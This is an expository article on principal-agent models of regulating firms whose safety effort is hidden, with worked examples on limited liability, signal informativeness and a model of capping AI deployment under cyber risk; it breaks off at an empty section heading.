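# Regulating a firm whose defensive effort the regulator cannot observe or induce: principal-agent models

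## The basic game between a regulator and a firm

A principal-agent model is a mathematical description of a relationship in which one party, the principal, sets rules or payments and another, the agent, then acts in its own interest. Economists use such models to study shareholders and managers, insurers and property owners, and landowners and sharecroppers. In the regulatory version, the principal is a public authority and the agent is a firm whose business may harm outsiders, for example through an oil spill, a fire or a leak of personal data. The firm can make the harm less likely by spending money on prevention, which is called its defensive effort. The firm pays for all of this effort, but outsiders get much of the benefit, and the authority usually cannot observe the spending.

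The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the 2016 economics prize, *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström*, traces the modern theory to formal results by James Mirrlees in 1975 and Bengt Holmström in 1979. It notes that earlier economists had worked out special cases. Steven Shavell suggested in 1979 that a firm causing random accidents can be modelled in the same way, and *Optimal Enforcement Strategy to Prevent Oil Spills* (Cohen, 1985) developed this suggestion into a full model of a government and a polluting firm.

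### The order of moves

The regulator moves first. It picks a policy instrument, such as a cap on output, a tax, a safety standard, an audit rate, a schedule of fines or a licence with conditions, and commits to it, so the firm can count on the regulator to apply it as announced. Commitment matters because a firm that expects the regulator to waive the fine after an accident will plan as if there were no fine.

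The firm moves second. It decides whether to operate and, if it does, chooses an activity level α and a defensive effort d. Cohen's model includes only effort. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi 2026), which models companies that deploy AI systems under the threat of cyberattack, includes both choices. The distinction is useful because a regulator can often count the activity (tankers at sea, production lines, users of a system) even when it cannot observe the effort.

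The firm's choice affects the probability of harm but does not determine whether harm occurs, so the regulator cannot simply infer negligence from an accident. In *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort*, Khan and Wright (2022) compare social media platforms with oil shippers and note that bad weather can cause a spill from a sound tanker.

In the last step, the regulator collects any penalties the policy provides for, if the evidence and the firm's assets allow it. In Cohen's model, the schedule of fines serves the same purpose as a wage contract between an employer and a worker.

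### Solving the game backwards

Economists solve a game like this by backward induction, analyzing the last decision first and then working back to the earlier one. The firm decides last, so they first find its best response to each policy the regulator might set, meaning the combination of activity and effort that earns the firm the most. The regulator then compares policies by what each will lead the firm to do.

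In an invented example, a factory can run two production lines. The first would earn it 14 and the second 8, before the costs of maintenance and accidents. Maintaining a line costs 3 and reduces its chance of an accident from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. Each accident costs the firm 10 and the neighbours 50.

The neighbours' 50 is the external harm, the damage to other people that the firm does not pay for. Choi writes total damage as (1 + e) times the firm's own loss, so e is the ratio of external harm to that loss. In the factory example, e is 5.

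Maintenance lowers the chance of an accident by 15 percentage points, which saves the firm an average of 1.5 per line. It costs 3, so the firm skips it. Each line still makes money for the firm after its own expected loss of 2, so the firm runs both. If the regulator can only limit the number of lines, it must decide knowing that any line it permits will run without maintenance. The expected damage from such a line to everyone, including the firm, is 20 per cent of 60, or 12. The first line earns 14, so it is worth running even without maintenance, but the second is not. The regulator therefore permits one line.

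| Arrangement | Lines running | Maintenance | Firm's expected profit | Net benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 2 | No | 18 | −2 |
| Cap of one line | 1 | No | 12 | 2 |
| Closure | 0 | None needed | 0 | 0 |
| A planner controls lines and maintenance | 2 | Yes | 15 | 10 |

A regulator that didn't work backward from the firm's response would make the wrong choice here. Considering only the engineering, it might permit both lines because a maintained second line earns 8, which exceeds the combined 6 for maintenance and expected damage. The firm would then run both lines without maintenance, and the neighbours would lose more than the factory gained.

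### First-best and second-best

The bottom row of the table is the first-best, the outcome a planner would choose if it controlled both activity and effort. The cap of one line gives the second-best, the best outcome the regulator can reach with the instrument it has, given how the firm will respond. Choi makes the same distinction between joint control of deployment and defence and control of deployment alone.

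What counts as second-best depends on which instruments the regulator has. Suppose for now that the same regulator can fine the factory 50 for every accident, that it detects every accident, and that the firm can always pay. Maintenance now saves the firm 15 per cent of 60, which is 9, and costs 3. The firm therefore maintains both lines, and the regulator achieves the first-best without inspecting the factory. Cohen reports as a standard result that if the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average profit, a suitable penalty on outcomes achieves the first-best even when nobody observes effort. Hidden effort alone therefore does not explain why policy falls short. Something must also prevent the penalty from working, and one candidate is limited liability, the fact that a firm cannot pay more than it owns.

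### The two constraints

The policy is s, the firm's expected profit under it is π(α, d | s), and the net benefit to everyone, counting external harm, is W(α, d). W excludes fines because a fine only transfers money from the firm to the state. The regulator chooses s to maximize W, but it cannot choose α and d freely because it must satisfy two conditions.

The incentive constraint requires that the activity and effort the regulator is counting on, α\* and d\*, be the firm's own most profitable choice:

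π(α\*, d\* | s) ≥ π(α, d | s) for every α and d that the policy leaves open to the firm.

This constraint builds the firm's best response into the regulator's problem. The first-best maximises the same W without the constraint, so the second-best value of W can equal the first-best value but not exceed it.

The participation constraint requires that the firm prefer operating to leaving:

π(α\*, d\* | s) ≥ π₀,

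where π₀ is what the firm would earn by closing or moving elsewhere, often set at zero.

In the factory example, the incentive constraint sets a minimum fine and the participation constraint sets a maximum. Maintenance is unprofitable if the fine is below 10 per accident, and any fine from 10 to 90 produces the first-best outcome. Above 90, the second line is unprofitable even with maintenance, and above 210 the firm shuts down, although a well-run factory is worth 10 to society. Cohen makes the same point about shipping in *Oil Spills*. Taken to its logical end, the economist Gary Becker's theory of punishment implies enormous fines and almost no monitoring, but such a policy would bankrupt any firm that spilled a few pints, and nobody would risk carrying oil.

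The participation constraint gets less attention in the textbook model because it holds automatically. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), the principal pays the agent and can never charge it, and the agent can always do nothing at no cost, so it never loses by taking part. A regulator that levies fines cannot assume that the constraint holds and must check it.

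Their running example also shows how to solve for the best policy one action at a time. The agent can do nothing, which costs nothing and produces nothing. It can make a moderate effort at a cost of 1, which brings the principal either 1 or 7 with equal probability, or a high effort at a cost of 2, which raises the chance of 7 to five in six. For each action one finds the cheapest payment scheme that makes the action the agent's best choice. Moderate effort requires an average payment of 1 and leaves the principal 3. To get high effort, the principal pays 3 when the result is 7 and nothing otherwise. That costs 2.5 on average and leaves 3.5, so it is the scheme to choose. (The agent then earns 0.5 from moderate and from high effort alike; by convention it settles ties in the principal's favour.)

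High effort is also the first-best action here, with a total surplus of 4. Because the principal cannot see the effort, it loses the half unit that the agent keeps. That loss would matter to an employer but not to a regulator like Cohen's, who is indifferent to who holds the money. In this respect, hidden effort is less of a problem for regulators than for employers.

A principal cannot induce an action through any scheme based on results if and only if some mixture of the agent's other actions yields the same probabilities of every observable outcome at a lower average cost. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz proved this in 1991, and Dütting and colleagues restate it. Suppose the factory's maintenance guarded only against a slow poisoning of the soil that nobody would detect for forty years. The accident record would look the same with or without the maintenance, so no fine tied to that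 record could make the firm pay for it.

### Hidden action and hidden information

So far, the regulator has known everything about the firm except what it does. Economists call this problem hidden action, or moral hazard. In hidden information, or adverse selection, the regulator does not know something about the firm itself, such as its costs or the size of the risk it runs. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two by timing: hidden information concerns the agent's type before the parties interact, and hidden action concerns what it does during the interaction.

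In the version of the standard hidden-action model that *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) sets out, the principal and the agent both know the cost of every action, the rewards and the probabilities. Both see the outcome, but only the agent observes which action it took. The principal can still work out what the agent will do. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, under an optimal contract the agent takes the desired action, and the principal knows it. The principal's problem in equilibrium is therefore that it cannot make payment depend on the action, rather than that it is uncertain which action the agent took.

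### Four reasons why a regulator may not control effort

The phrase "the regulator does not control safety effort" covers at least four situations, which can overlap and call for different remedies. The factory example can illustrate all of them.

**The regulator cannot observe the effort.** Suppose a plant's maintenance crew works at night behind a locked gate, and the inspector learns only whether the plant has burned down. Visits or sensors would help by letting the regulator monitor the crew. A fine on accidents would also help, and it doesn't require observing the crew.

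**The regulator observes the effort but cannot prove it.** An inspector may hear the bearings grind and know that nobody has greased them for a year, but a court will read the service log, which is complete and signed. Mathematically, this is the same as not observing the effort, since no penalty can depend on d in either case. The Academy's paper treats the two cases together for that reason and adds that parties may also struggle to describe the right action in advance. In practice the cases differ, because an inspector who knows the truth can still use it in decisions that need little proof, such as where to inspect next month. The Academy's paper also describes a more general solution, which it credits to Oliver Hart and his collaborators. Where performance contracts are hard to write or enforce, a careful allocation of decision rights can substitute for them. A cap on activity can be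 seen as an example, since the regulator takes over the decision about α because it cannot reward or punish d.

**The regulator can work out the firm's defensive effort but cannot control it.** If it knows that maintenance costs the firm 3 and saves it 1.5, it can correctly conclude that the firm does none. If the law only lets it license production lines, it can use this knowledge only to decide how many to license. The regulator in Choi's model is in this position. It computes the firm's defence for each level of deployment, substitutes the result into the calculation of social welfare, and then sets deployment. A cap on deployment reduces the total amount of defence, because less deployment needs less defending, but it does not change how the firm decides how much defence each unit of deployment gets. Monitoring the plant would not help, because the regulator already knows how much effort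 the firm makes. The regulator would need a new power, or the firm's own stake in avoiding accidents would have to change.

**The regulator can neither infer the effort nor change it.** Suppose that only the manager knows whether maintenance costs 3 per line or 1. If it costs 1, the firm maintains its lines unprompted, and the regulator should allow two lines, which give a net benefit of 14, compared with 10 from one line. If it costs 3, the regulator should allow only one. If the regulator must set the same cap for every factory, either cap will be wrong for some of them. With these figures, it should allow two lines if it thinks the low cost is more likely than not, and one line otherwise.

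The loss in this fourth case comes from hidden information as well as hidden action, and stronger powers over effort would only partly repair it. Khan and Wright examine a regulator that can set a required level of effort, has the same technical ability as the platform and knows the cost of the harm. They show that if the regulator does not know the platform's cost of effort, no required level will always induce the socially best effort. *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (2021) models the combination as a two-stage game in which the agent first reports its cost and then chooses its action. The incentive constraint therefore requires the contract to make it worth the agent's while both to report its true cost and to take the action prescribed for an agent with that cost.

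## Why fines and liability may fail to induce hidden effort

In the factory example, a fine on accidents was enough to secure first-best maintenance. If that worked in general, a regulator would have little reason to cap deployment or write safety standards. It could charge the firm for the damage from any accident and let the firm decide how careful to be. Anyone who proposes a cap therefore has to explain why a fine would fail.

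### The full-liability benchmark

Let H be the harm an accident does to outsiders, p(d) the probability of an accident when the firm spends d on prevention, and b the benefit of the activity before these costs. The net benefit to everyone is

W = b − d − p(d)H.

Now charge a risk-neutral firm H whenever an accident happens. Its average profit is

π = b − d − p(d)H.

W and π are identical, so the effort that maximises one maximises the other. At that effort, −p′(d)H = 1, meaning the last unit of spending reduces expected harm by one unit. The firm also operates only if b exceeds d + p(d)H, which is when society would want it to. These results still hold if b, p and H depend on deployment α, because W and π remain identical. If the accident damages the firm's own property too, the fine still needs to cover only the harm to others, because the firm already takes its own loss into account.

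Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls the effort that minimises d + p(d)H the efficient level of care. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for every accident, however careful it was. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes the employer's version, in which the principal rents out the business for a fixed fee and a risk-neutral agent who keeps everything above the fee chooses first-best effort. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that a principal gains nothing from monitoring such an agent.

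A regulator that charges a firm for the harm it causes must measure that harm after an accident, but it need not know what prevention costs or how well it works, because the firm weighs these itself. Khan and Wright describe a regulator that cannot set the right level of effort without knowing the platform's costs. It would not need to know them if it could charge the platform for the harm.

The proof relies on two assumptions, either of which can be false. It assumes that the firm pays H in full after every accident, and that a loss of 100 matters to the firm exactly 100 times as much as a loss of 1.

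### A firm that cannot pay

In an invented example, the accident probability is 1/(1+d), where d is the firm's effort, and the harm is 100. With no effort, an accident is certain. The total cost to society, d + 100/(1+d), is lowest where (1+d)² = 100, so the efficient effort is 9. The accident probability is then one in ten, and the total cost is 19, with 9 for effort and 10 for expected harm. A firm that pays for all the harm chooses this efficient level of effort.

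Suppose instead that the firm owns only 25. It loses 25 in an accident whether the court orders it to pay 25 or 100, so it minimises d + 25/(1+d) and chooses an effort of 4. The chance of an accident doubles to 20 per cent, and the total cost rises to 24. The firm bears only 9 of this: 4 for effort and an average of 5 in damages.

Shavell calls such a firm judgment-proof, his term for any party that cannot pay everything it owes. He proved that under strict liability a firm with very few assets takes no care, and that above some threshold care rises with assets. In the example, a firm with assets A of 1 or less makes no effort, and one with assets between 1 and 100 chooses effort √A − 1. Effort reaches the efficient level only when the firm's assets cover all the harm it could cause.

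Insolvency also distorts the decision to operate. Suppose a firm has assets of 25 and its business earns 15 before the costs of care and accidents. The firm opens because it expects to make 6. Society loses 9, and would lose 4 even if the firm took efficient care, so the business should not exist. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million. Because it can lose only its assets, it may decide to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on the plant's safety.

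The size of the disaster also stops mattering to the firm once the harm exceeds its assets. With assets of 25, it pays the same for a harm of 100 as for one of 10,000, so it gains nothing from equipment that would reduce the larger disaster to the smaller. *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments* (2008) gives a general result. If a limit on payments makes the principal worse off, the cheapest contract that induces a given effort sets payments at the limit over some range of outcomes. For a regulator and a judgment-proof firm, that range is the set of worst accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) adds that the prospect of a government bailout limits a firm's losses in the same way. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, lists judgment-proofness among the distortions to examine in companies developing the most advanced AI systems.

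A regulator that cannot punish enough might try rewards. *Limited liability contracts between principal and agent* (Sappington, 1983) studies this problem in a private contract where the principal can impose only a limited penalty on a risk-neutral agent. Paying for good results can replace some of the missing punishment, but it leaves the agent with money that the principal would rather keep. The principal may therefore settle for less than efficient effort in order to pay out less. *Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices* (Innes, 1990) is a standard reference for this result.

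A regulator that does not care whether the state or the firm has the money has no such reason to hold back. In the example, it could take the firm's 25 after an accident and pay it 75 for every period without one. The difference between the two outcomes is again 100, so the firm chooses an effort of 9. But the firm's average profit is now b + 56, so even a business that loses money would open to collect the reward. The state would pay each firm 67.5 on average, and the reward would correct the firm's effort but distort its decision about whether to operate. An entry fee of 75 would solve this, but the firm has only 25.

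Balmaceda, Balceiro and Correa, in *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem*, measure the loss from limited liability as the ratio of welfare under the best effort to welfare in equilibrium. If better results are always stronger evidence of higher effort, the largest possible ratio equals the number of effort levels open to the agent. The equilibrium can therefore lose half of the attainable welfare with two effort levels, and nine-tenths with ten. These are worst cases for a principal that maximises its own payoff. A regulator that maximises welfare could offer the same contract, so it would do at least as well.

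A negligence rule would help if courts could observe effort. Under negligence, the firm pays only if its effort fell below a legal standard, which Shavell sets at the efficient level. In the example, a firm with assets of 25 can spend 9 and owe nothing, or spend 4 and expect to pay 5. Both cost 9, so it is indifferent, and any richer firm complies. Negligence secures efficient effort from firms with assets of 25 or more, whereas strict liability requires 100. The incentive is stronger because meeting the standard removes liability altogether, while under strict liability extra care only makes a payment less likely. But the court must be able to establish d, which it cannot do when effort is hidden. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) analyses two other remedies available to lawmakers, requiring firms to hold more assets or to insure.

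### Prevention paid for out of the same assets

Shavell's model assumes that care costs no money, as with a driver's attention. Shavell acknowledged in a footnote that spending on care would leave the injurer with less to pay in damages, but judged the effect unimportant. T. Randolph Beard showed in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990) that this effect can reverse Shavell's result. A railway that installs crossing gates pays for them with money that its victims might otherwise have claimed, so the victims bear part of the cost.

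Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, give a simplified version of Beard's argument. If the firm spends d beforehand, an accident can cost it at most A − d. While that limit binds, it minimises d + p(d)(A − d), which gives the condition

−p′(d)(A − d) = 1 − p(d).

The right-hand side is what a unit of care costs the firm. It is less than 1 because, with probability p(d), the firm would have lost that unit to the victims anyway. The left-hand side is what that unit saves the firm, and it is lower than under full liability because the firm has less than H to lose. Care can therefore end up below or above the efficient level. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) also examines how the results depend on whether care costs money.

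In the example, a firm with assets of 25 now chooses about 4.1 instead of 4. A firm with 105 chooses about 9.3, slightly more than the efficient 9. Only firms with assets between 99 and about 109 exceed the efficient level, and a richer firm chooses 9. Miceli and Segerson find more generally that firms take too little care at low assets, too much over some middle range, and the efficient amount above that range. They also find that a firm never spends everything it owns on care.

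Beard's effect does little to strengthen a firm's incentive to prevent catastrophes. The discount on care equals the probability of the accident, so if that probability is one in a thousand, a unit of care still costs the firm 0.999 instead of 1. The effect also doesn't reduce the gap between the harm and the most the firm can lose.

Miceli and Segerson assume that a victim sues only if the firm's remaining assets, after it has paid its own lawyers, exceed the cost of suing. A firm can then avoid lawsuits by spending down its assets. If a trial costs each side 12 in the example, a firm with assets of 33 spends 9 on care. This leaves 24, just enough to cover both sides' legal costs, so nobody sues. A firm with assets of 35 would have to spend 11 to avoid suits, but spending 5 and facing them is cheaper, so the richer firm takes less care.

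### Harm that nobody traces in time

The firm in the earlier example has assets of 25, and its effort does not reduce them. If investigators trace only a quarter of accidents to the firm responsible, this firm expects to pay 6.25 per accident and chooses an effort of 1.5. Accidents then happen 40 per cent of the time, and the total cost is 41.5.

| Situation | Expected payment per accident | Effort | Chance of accident | Firm's own cost | Total cost |
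|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm pays for all harm | 100 | 9 | 10% | 19 | 19 |
| Assets of 25 | 25 | 4 | 20% | 9 | 24 |
| Assets of 25, one accident in four traced | 6.25 | 1.5 | 40% | 4 | 41.5 |
| No liability | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100 |

The gap between the last two columns is the cost that outsiders bear. It is 15 when only the firm's assets limit its liability, and 37.5 when most of its accidents also go untraced. In the second case, any business worth between 4 and 41.5 would open and leave society worse off.

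Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that legal scholars have used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof injurer" as synonyms, and propose distinguishing untraced firms from insolvent ones. The distinction is sensible because a larger fine can solve the first problem but not the second. If investigators trace a rich firm only a quarter of the time, the regulator can raise the fine from 100 to 400. The firm then pays an average of 100 per accident and chooses the efficient effort. But if a firm has only 25, raising the fine has no effect because the firm cannot pay more than 25.

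The law may block the larger fine even when the firm could pay it. Compensatory damages cannot exceed the harm, so a rich firm that can be traced a quarter of the time expects to pay 25 per accident and chooses an effort of 4. A statutory maximum fine of 25 has the same effect when tracing is perfect. Legislators can repeal such a maximum, unlike a shortage of assets, but a high maximum deters a firm only if it expects the regulator to use it. Shavell also considers criminal penalties, because the threat of prison may influence people who have too few assets for financial penalties to deter them, but he notes that criminal penalties are costly for society to impose.

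Khan and Wright point out that Cohen's first-best result for oil spills also requires that the authorities can identify the firm responsible. They consider this much harder for disinformation, where many accounts and platforms may contribute to a riot and nobody can show which failure of moderation caused it.

When a harm appears long after the negligence that caused it, a fine deters less because the firm may no longer exist to pay it. Delay alone would not distort the decision of a firm that discounts the future at the same rate as the public, since the fine comes when the harm does. A firm with a 5 per cent chance of closing each year has about a one-in-four chance of surviving for 27 years. For a harm that surfaces then, it has the same incentive to take care as a firm whose accidents investigators trace a quarter of the time. Managers may leave well before those 27 years are up. Holmström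 argues that pay should depend on information that arrives late, and he suspects that executives may still not have to hold their stock options for long enough.

### Firms that dislike risk

Trout treats firms as typically risk-neutral, which may be a fair assumption for a large company with many shareholders. The assumption fits less well when a family has all its savings in one factory.

Shavell expects a risk-averse injurer who must pay for all the harm to take more care than is efficient. But the firm then carries a risk that the state or an insurer could carry more cheaply. If the regulator lowers the fine to reduce that risk, the firm's effort falls. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that under fairly general conditions no scheme based on outcomes avoids this trade-off, so the second-best is strictly worse than the first-best.

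In Holmström's example, a repairman's effort determines how long, on average, a machine runs before it breaks down. If the owner could observe his effort, she would pay a fixed wage of 1/4, and he would supply an effort of 1. Because she cannot, she must make his pay rise with the time the machine runs, which exposes him to the risk of bad luck. The best such contract induces an effort of only 1/2, and Holmström's measure of joint welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16. The whole loss comes from the repairman's dislike of risk, since he could pay any penalty in the contract and the owner can always tell when the machine has stopped.

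A simpler version in Holmström's lecture gives a formula. Suppose that pay is a straight-line function of the result and the noise in the result follows a normal distribution. The share of the result that the agent should bear is then

k = 1/(1 + rσ²c″),

where r measures the agent's dislike of risk, σ² the variance of the noise and c″ how fast the marginal cost of effort rises. With r = 0, the share is 1, which is the full-liability benchmark. If rσ²c″ equals 1, the agent should bear half. A noisier measure calls for a weaker incentive, so the regulator has a reason to look for better measures.

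### Which signals are worth using

Holmström's 1979 paper also settles when an additional measure helps. According to his informativeness principle, a signal is worth using if, and only if, it says something about effort that the signals already in use do not. Let x be the existing signal and y the new one. The new signal is worthless if their joint probability can be written as

f(x, y | d) = g(x | d) · h(y | x).

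Here the firm's effort d affects x, but once x is known, the probability of y no longer depends on d. So y adds no information about effort beyond what x provides, and basing the penalty on y would only add risk.

The principle allows a regulator to use facts that the firm cannot control. A spill in a calm sea is stronger evidence of poor maintenance than a spill in a hurricane, so the fine should depend on the weather. Holmström extends the repairman example to a case where the owner can find out whether the repairman looks after the part that broke. She should pay him more when he doesn't. Using this information means that inducing a given effort costs her less. An investigation into the cause of an accident helps a regulator in the same way.

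A penalty should not depend on facts that reveal nothing about effort, even if they seem relevant. Suppose a householder can prevent burglaries but cannot influence how much a burglar takes. Holmström shows that a risk-neutral insurer should cover all of the loss above a fixed deductible, because the size of the loss gives no further information about the householder's precautions. By the same reasoning, if a firm's effort affects only the chance of an accident, a fine that varies with the damage exposes a risk-averse firm to extra risk without improving its incentives.

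Holmström's result holds however noisy the signal is, if it costs nothing to collect and use, but it does not measure how much the signal is worth. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014) cites a related 1983 result by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart that if one set of signals contains all the information in another, the agency problem costs less with the richer set. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018) extended the principle to cases in which Holmström's mathematical method does not apply. These results do not matter for a risk-neutral firm that can pay for all the harm it causes, because the fine alone produces the first-best.

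### Why a very rare disaster is a poor signal

Suppose a careful firm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster each year and a careless one has a 4 in 10,000 chance. The careful firm has a 99.9 per cent chance of going ten years without a disaster, and the careless one has a 99.6 per cent chance, so a clean record is almost no evidence of effort. A regulator would have to watch the careless firm for about 7,500 years to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one disaster. Watching a thousand such firms would reduce this to seven or eight years, but the regulator would still know little about any one of them.

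A disaster is better evidence of carelessness, since it is four times as likely at a careless firm. But the fine must be very large to make the firm take care. If care costs 1 a year and lowers the annual probability of disaster by 3 in 10,000, it pays only if a disaster would cost the firm more than about 3,333. A firm with assets of 25 can lose no more than that, so a year of care saves it less than 0.01 in expected penalties.

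If a careful firm has a near miss, such as a valve that fails without releasing anything, in 10 per cent of years and a careless firm has one in 40 per cent, the ratio is four to one, as it is for disasters. A single near miss is therefore as strong evidence as a single disaster. But near misses happen a thousand times as often, so a fine of 3.4 is enough to make care worthwhile, and the firm with assets of 25 can pay it.

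Punishment can induce effort even when it is rarely imposed. In an example by James Mirrlees that Holmström discusses, the result equals the agent's effort plus normally distributed noise, so an extremely bad result is overwhelmingly more likely from a lazy agent than from a diligent one. The principal can come as close as it likes to the first-best by paying a fixed wage and reserving a terrible punishment for results below a very low threshold. Diligent agents almost never suffer the punishment, so they bear hardly any risk.

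Holmström calls Mirrlees's example extremely unrealistic, and industrial disasters differ from it in two ways. In the example, the evidence of low effort grows stronger without limit as results get worse, whereas a disaster at a plant may be only four times as likely under poor management. The example also allows punishments of any size, but a firm can lose no more than it owns.

The firm usually records its own near misses. If the regulator fines each one, the firm can reduce its fines by improving its valves or by filing fewer reports, and filing fewer reports may be easier. Holmström describes this as a general hazard when an agent has several tasks and some are easier to measure than others. He cites BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and thinks pressure to explore more aggressively was probably one of the causes. Successful exploration is easy to measure, but it is much harder to tell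 whether crews are following safety rules strictly, and a slight delay in repairing a backup system can seem to carry almost no risk.

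## A model in which the regulator controls only deployment

A regulator that cannot make fines work may still be able to limit the amount of risky activity. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, Choi calculates the best such limit for a model of cyberattacks. The firm in this model deploys AI but need not have developed it. For example, it might be a bank that buys an AI system and connects it to customer records and the payment network. Each connection makes the system more useful to the bank but also gives an intruder who takes control of the system more to steal or damage.

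### The firm's profit

The firm chooses how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on defence, d, for example on monitoring and incident response. It takes three other quantities as given. Capability θ measures how powerful the AI system is. Organisational readiness μ includes redesigned workflows and well-kept data, which make AI more productive without making a breach worse. Loss severity λ depends on how well the firm has separated its computer systems from one another and restricted what each can do. Choi treats λ as fixed because firms build that architecture over years.

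The firm's profit is

π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − p(α, d) · L − d.

The first term is the value of the work the AI does. The second is the cost of coordinating and integrating it, which grows faster than deployment. Without cyber risk, the firm would choose α = θ + μ. Deployment is an index of intensity and can exceed 1.

The probability of a breach is

p(α, d) = α/(α + d).

Economists often use this formula for contests in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Here deployment opens ways in for attackers and defence closes them. If α and d are equal, an attack succeeds half the time. The formula covers only the extra exposure from using AI. With no defence, p equals 1, which means that all of this extra exposure is undefended, but a breach of the whole company is still not certain.

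The damage from a breach is

L = λαθ.

Damage rises with α because a breach can spread further through a company that uses AI widely. It rises with θ because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access to data and more authority to act, while their controls fail to keep up. Most of Choi's results depend on this assumption. If a bank could install a better AI system without giving it any more access, θ would disappear from this formula.

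The survey evidence is consistent with the idea that connections create openings. IBM (2026) reported that more than 20 per cent of the organisations in its annual study of data breaches had suffered a breach aimed at AI models or applications. Compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins were among the most common causes, at 27 per cent. The survey does not show that more capable systems receive more authority, and Choi acknowledges that no existing dataset records this.

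### How much the firm defends and deploys

The breach probability depends only on the ratio of defence to deployment, so it is easiest to work with defence per unit of deployment, x = d/α. Each unit deployed then costs the firm

x + λθ/(1 + x)

in security, where the first part is defence and the second is expected damage. A little more defence costs 1 per unit of x and saves λθ/(1 + x)². When x is zero the saving is λθ. If λθ is 1 or less, defence never pays for itself and the firm buys none. If λθ is above 1, the firm adds defence until (1 + x)² = λθ, which gives

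d = α(√(λθ) − 1).

The breach probability is then 1/√(λθ), which does not contain α. A firm that doubles its deployment also doubles its defence, so an attack is as likely to succeed as before. Likewise, when a regulator forces the firm to halve its deployment, the firm halves its defence and the breach probability does not change.

At this level of defence, security costs the firm 2√(λθ) − 1 per unit deployed, of which √(λθ) is expected damage and the rest is defence. Subtracting this from the value of the AI's work leaves

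π = [θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)]α − α²/2.

Profit is highest when α equals the expression in square brackets, so the firm's preferred deployment is

α\* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ),

and its profit is half the square of that number. When λθ is 1 or less, each unit costs the firm λθ in undefended damage, and it deploys θ + μ − λθ. The two formulas agree where λθ equals 1. Choi also assumes that λ is below μ + 1, which guarantees that the unregulated firm deploys something.

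### The planner's choice and the regulator's

A breach at a bank also costs its customers and business partners eL, where e is the external share of harm. Welfare is the firm's profit minus the expected value of that cost:

W = π − e · p · L.

A planner who controls both deployment and defence faces the same problem as the firm, except that every breach costs 1 + e times as much. The first-best therefore follows from replacing λ by (1 + e)λ in the firm's formulas:

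α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√((1 + e)λθ), with d = α(√((1 + e)λθ) − 1).

The regulator in Choi's model can set α but not d. It knows that the firm will respond to any limit with √(λθ) − 1 units of defence per unit deployed, so each unit will cause expected external harm of e√(λθ). Subtracting that from the firm's own calculation gives

W = [θ + μ + 1 − (2 + e)√(λθ)]α − α²/2,

and the second-best deployment is again the expression in square brackets:

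α = θ + μ + 1 − (2 + e)√(λθ).

If either social formula gives a negative number, the right amount of deployment is zero. Choi proves that the second-best level never exceeds the first-best level, which never exceeds the level the firm would choose.

When λθ is 1 or less, the firm doesn't defend at all, and the second-best deployment is θ + μ − (1 + e)λθ. A cap cannot make the firm defend, because the firm compares the price of defence with its own losses and a cap changes neither. If (1 + e)λθ is also 1 or less, the planner would buy no defence either, and a cap alone achieves the first-best. Otherwise the planner would defend. With λ = 0.4, θ = μ = 2 and e = 1, the firm deploys 3.2 undefended units and welfare is 2.56. The best cap is 2.4, which raises welfare to 2.88. The planner would deploy 2.47, spend 0.65 on defence and reach 3.05. The regulator's lack of control over defence lowers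 welfare by only 0.17 here because breaches are mild.

### A worked case

Choi's illustration for financial services has λ = 1.25, θ = μ = 2 and e = 1. The paper gives the firm's deployment and the second-best cap for this case but not welfare, which one can calculate by substituting each pair of α and d into W.

Here λθ is 2.5, and its square root is about 1.58. The unregulated firm spends 0.58 on defence for each unit it deploys, and an attack succeeds with probability 0.63. The firm deploys 5 − 2 × 1.58, or 1.84 units. It would have deployed 4 without cyber risk, so the risk of a breach cuts its deployment by more than half. Outsiders still lose 2.91 on average, while the firm earns 1.69.

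| Arrangement | Deployment | Defence | Breach probability | Firm's profit before any tax or charge | Expected external harm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 1.84 | 1.07 | 0.63 | 1.69 | 2.91 | −1.22 |
| Best cap on deployment | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Defence mandate of 1.24 per unit | 1.65 | 2.03 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 1.84 | −0.49 |
| First-best | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.14 |

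The best cap cuts deployment by 86 per cent. Total defence falls by the same proportion, so each remaining unit is as badly protected as before, and all the benefit comes from having less AI in use. The cap raises welfare by 1.25, but a complete ban would have raised it by 1.22, so nearly all of the improvement comes from stopping deployment that should not have happened. The remaining 0.03 is society's gain from using the technology, less than a quarter of the 0.14 available at the first-best.

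At the first-best, the planner allows twice as much deployment as under the cap and spends more than four times as much on defence. Total external harm is also higher, at 0.59 against 0.41, although each deployed unit does less harm. A regulator that judged its policy only by harm to outsiders would therefore prefer the cap and overlook the welfare lost under it.

Given the firm's weak defence, the cap must also be below about 0.51 to do better than a ban. First-best deployment is 0.53, so a regulator that set the cap at that level would gain nothing by allowing the technology.

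### A tax on deployment

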